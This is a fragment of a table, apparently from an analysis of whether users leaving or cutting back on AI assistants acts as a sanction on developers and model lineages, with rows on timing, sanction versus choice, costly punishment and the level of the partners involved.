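| Before or after | Yes for users' losses and for what the developer knows; no for the model's sunk cost | Developer and model lineage | The GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra | Staged releases blur the line |
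| Sanction or choice | No where leaving is the only effective response; yes where a penalty leaves the relationship in place | One act for most subscribers; separate acts for a company dealing with an account | Reports of partial withdrawal; reasoning about fees | People can cut back without leaving |
| Sanction or costly punishment | Unproven | Person and assistant | Akata and colleagues; *Social Priors* | Most of the models are old, and no game tested a penalty for bad service |
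| Level of the partners | Yes, as a rule for describing cases | Developer and model lineage | The changes combined in the GPT-4o update | Developers design the groups, so they don't differ by chance |
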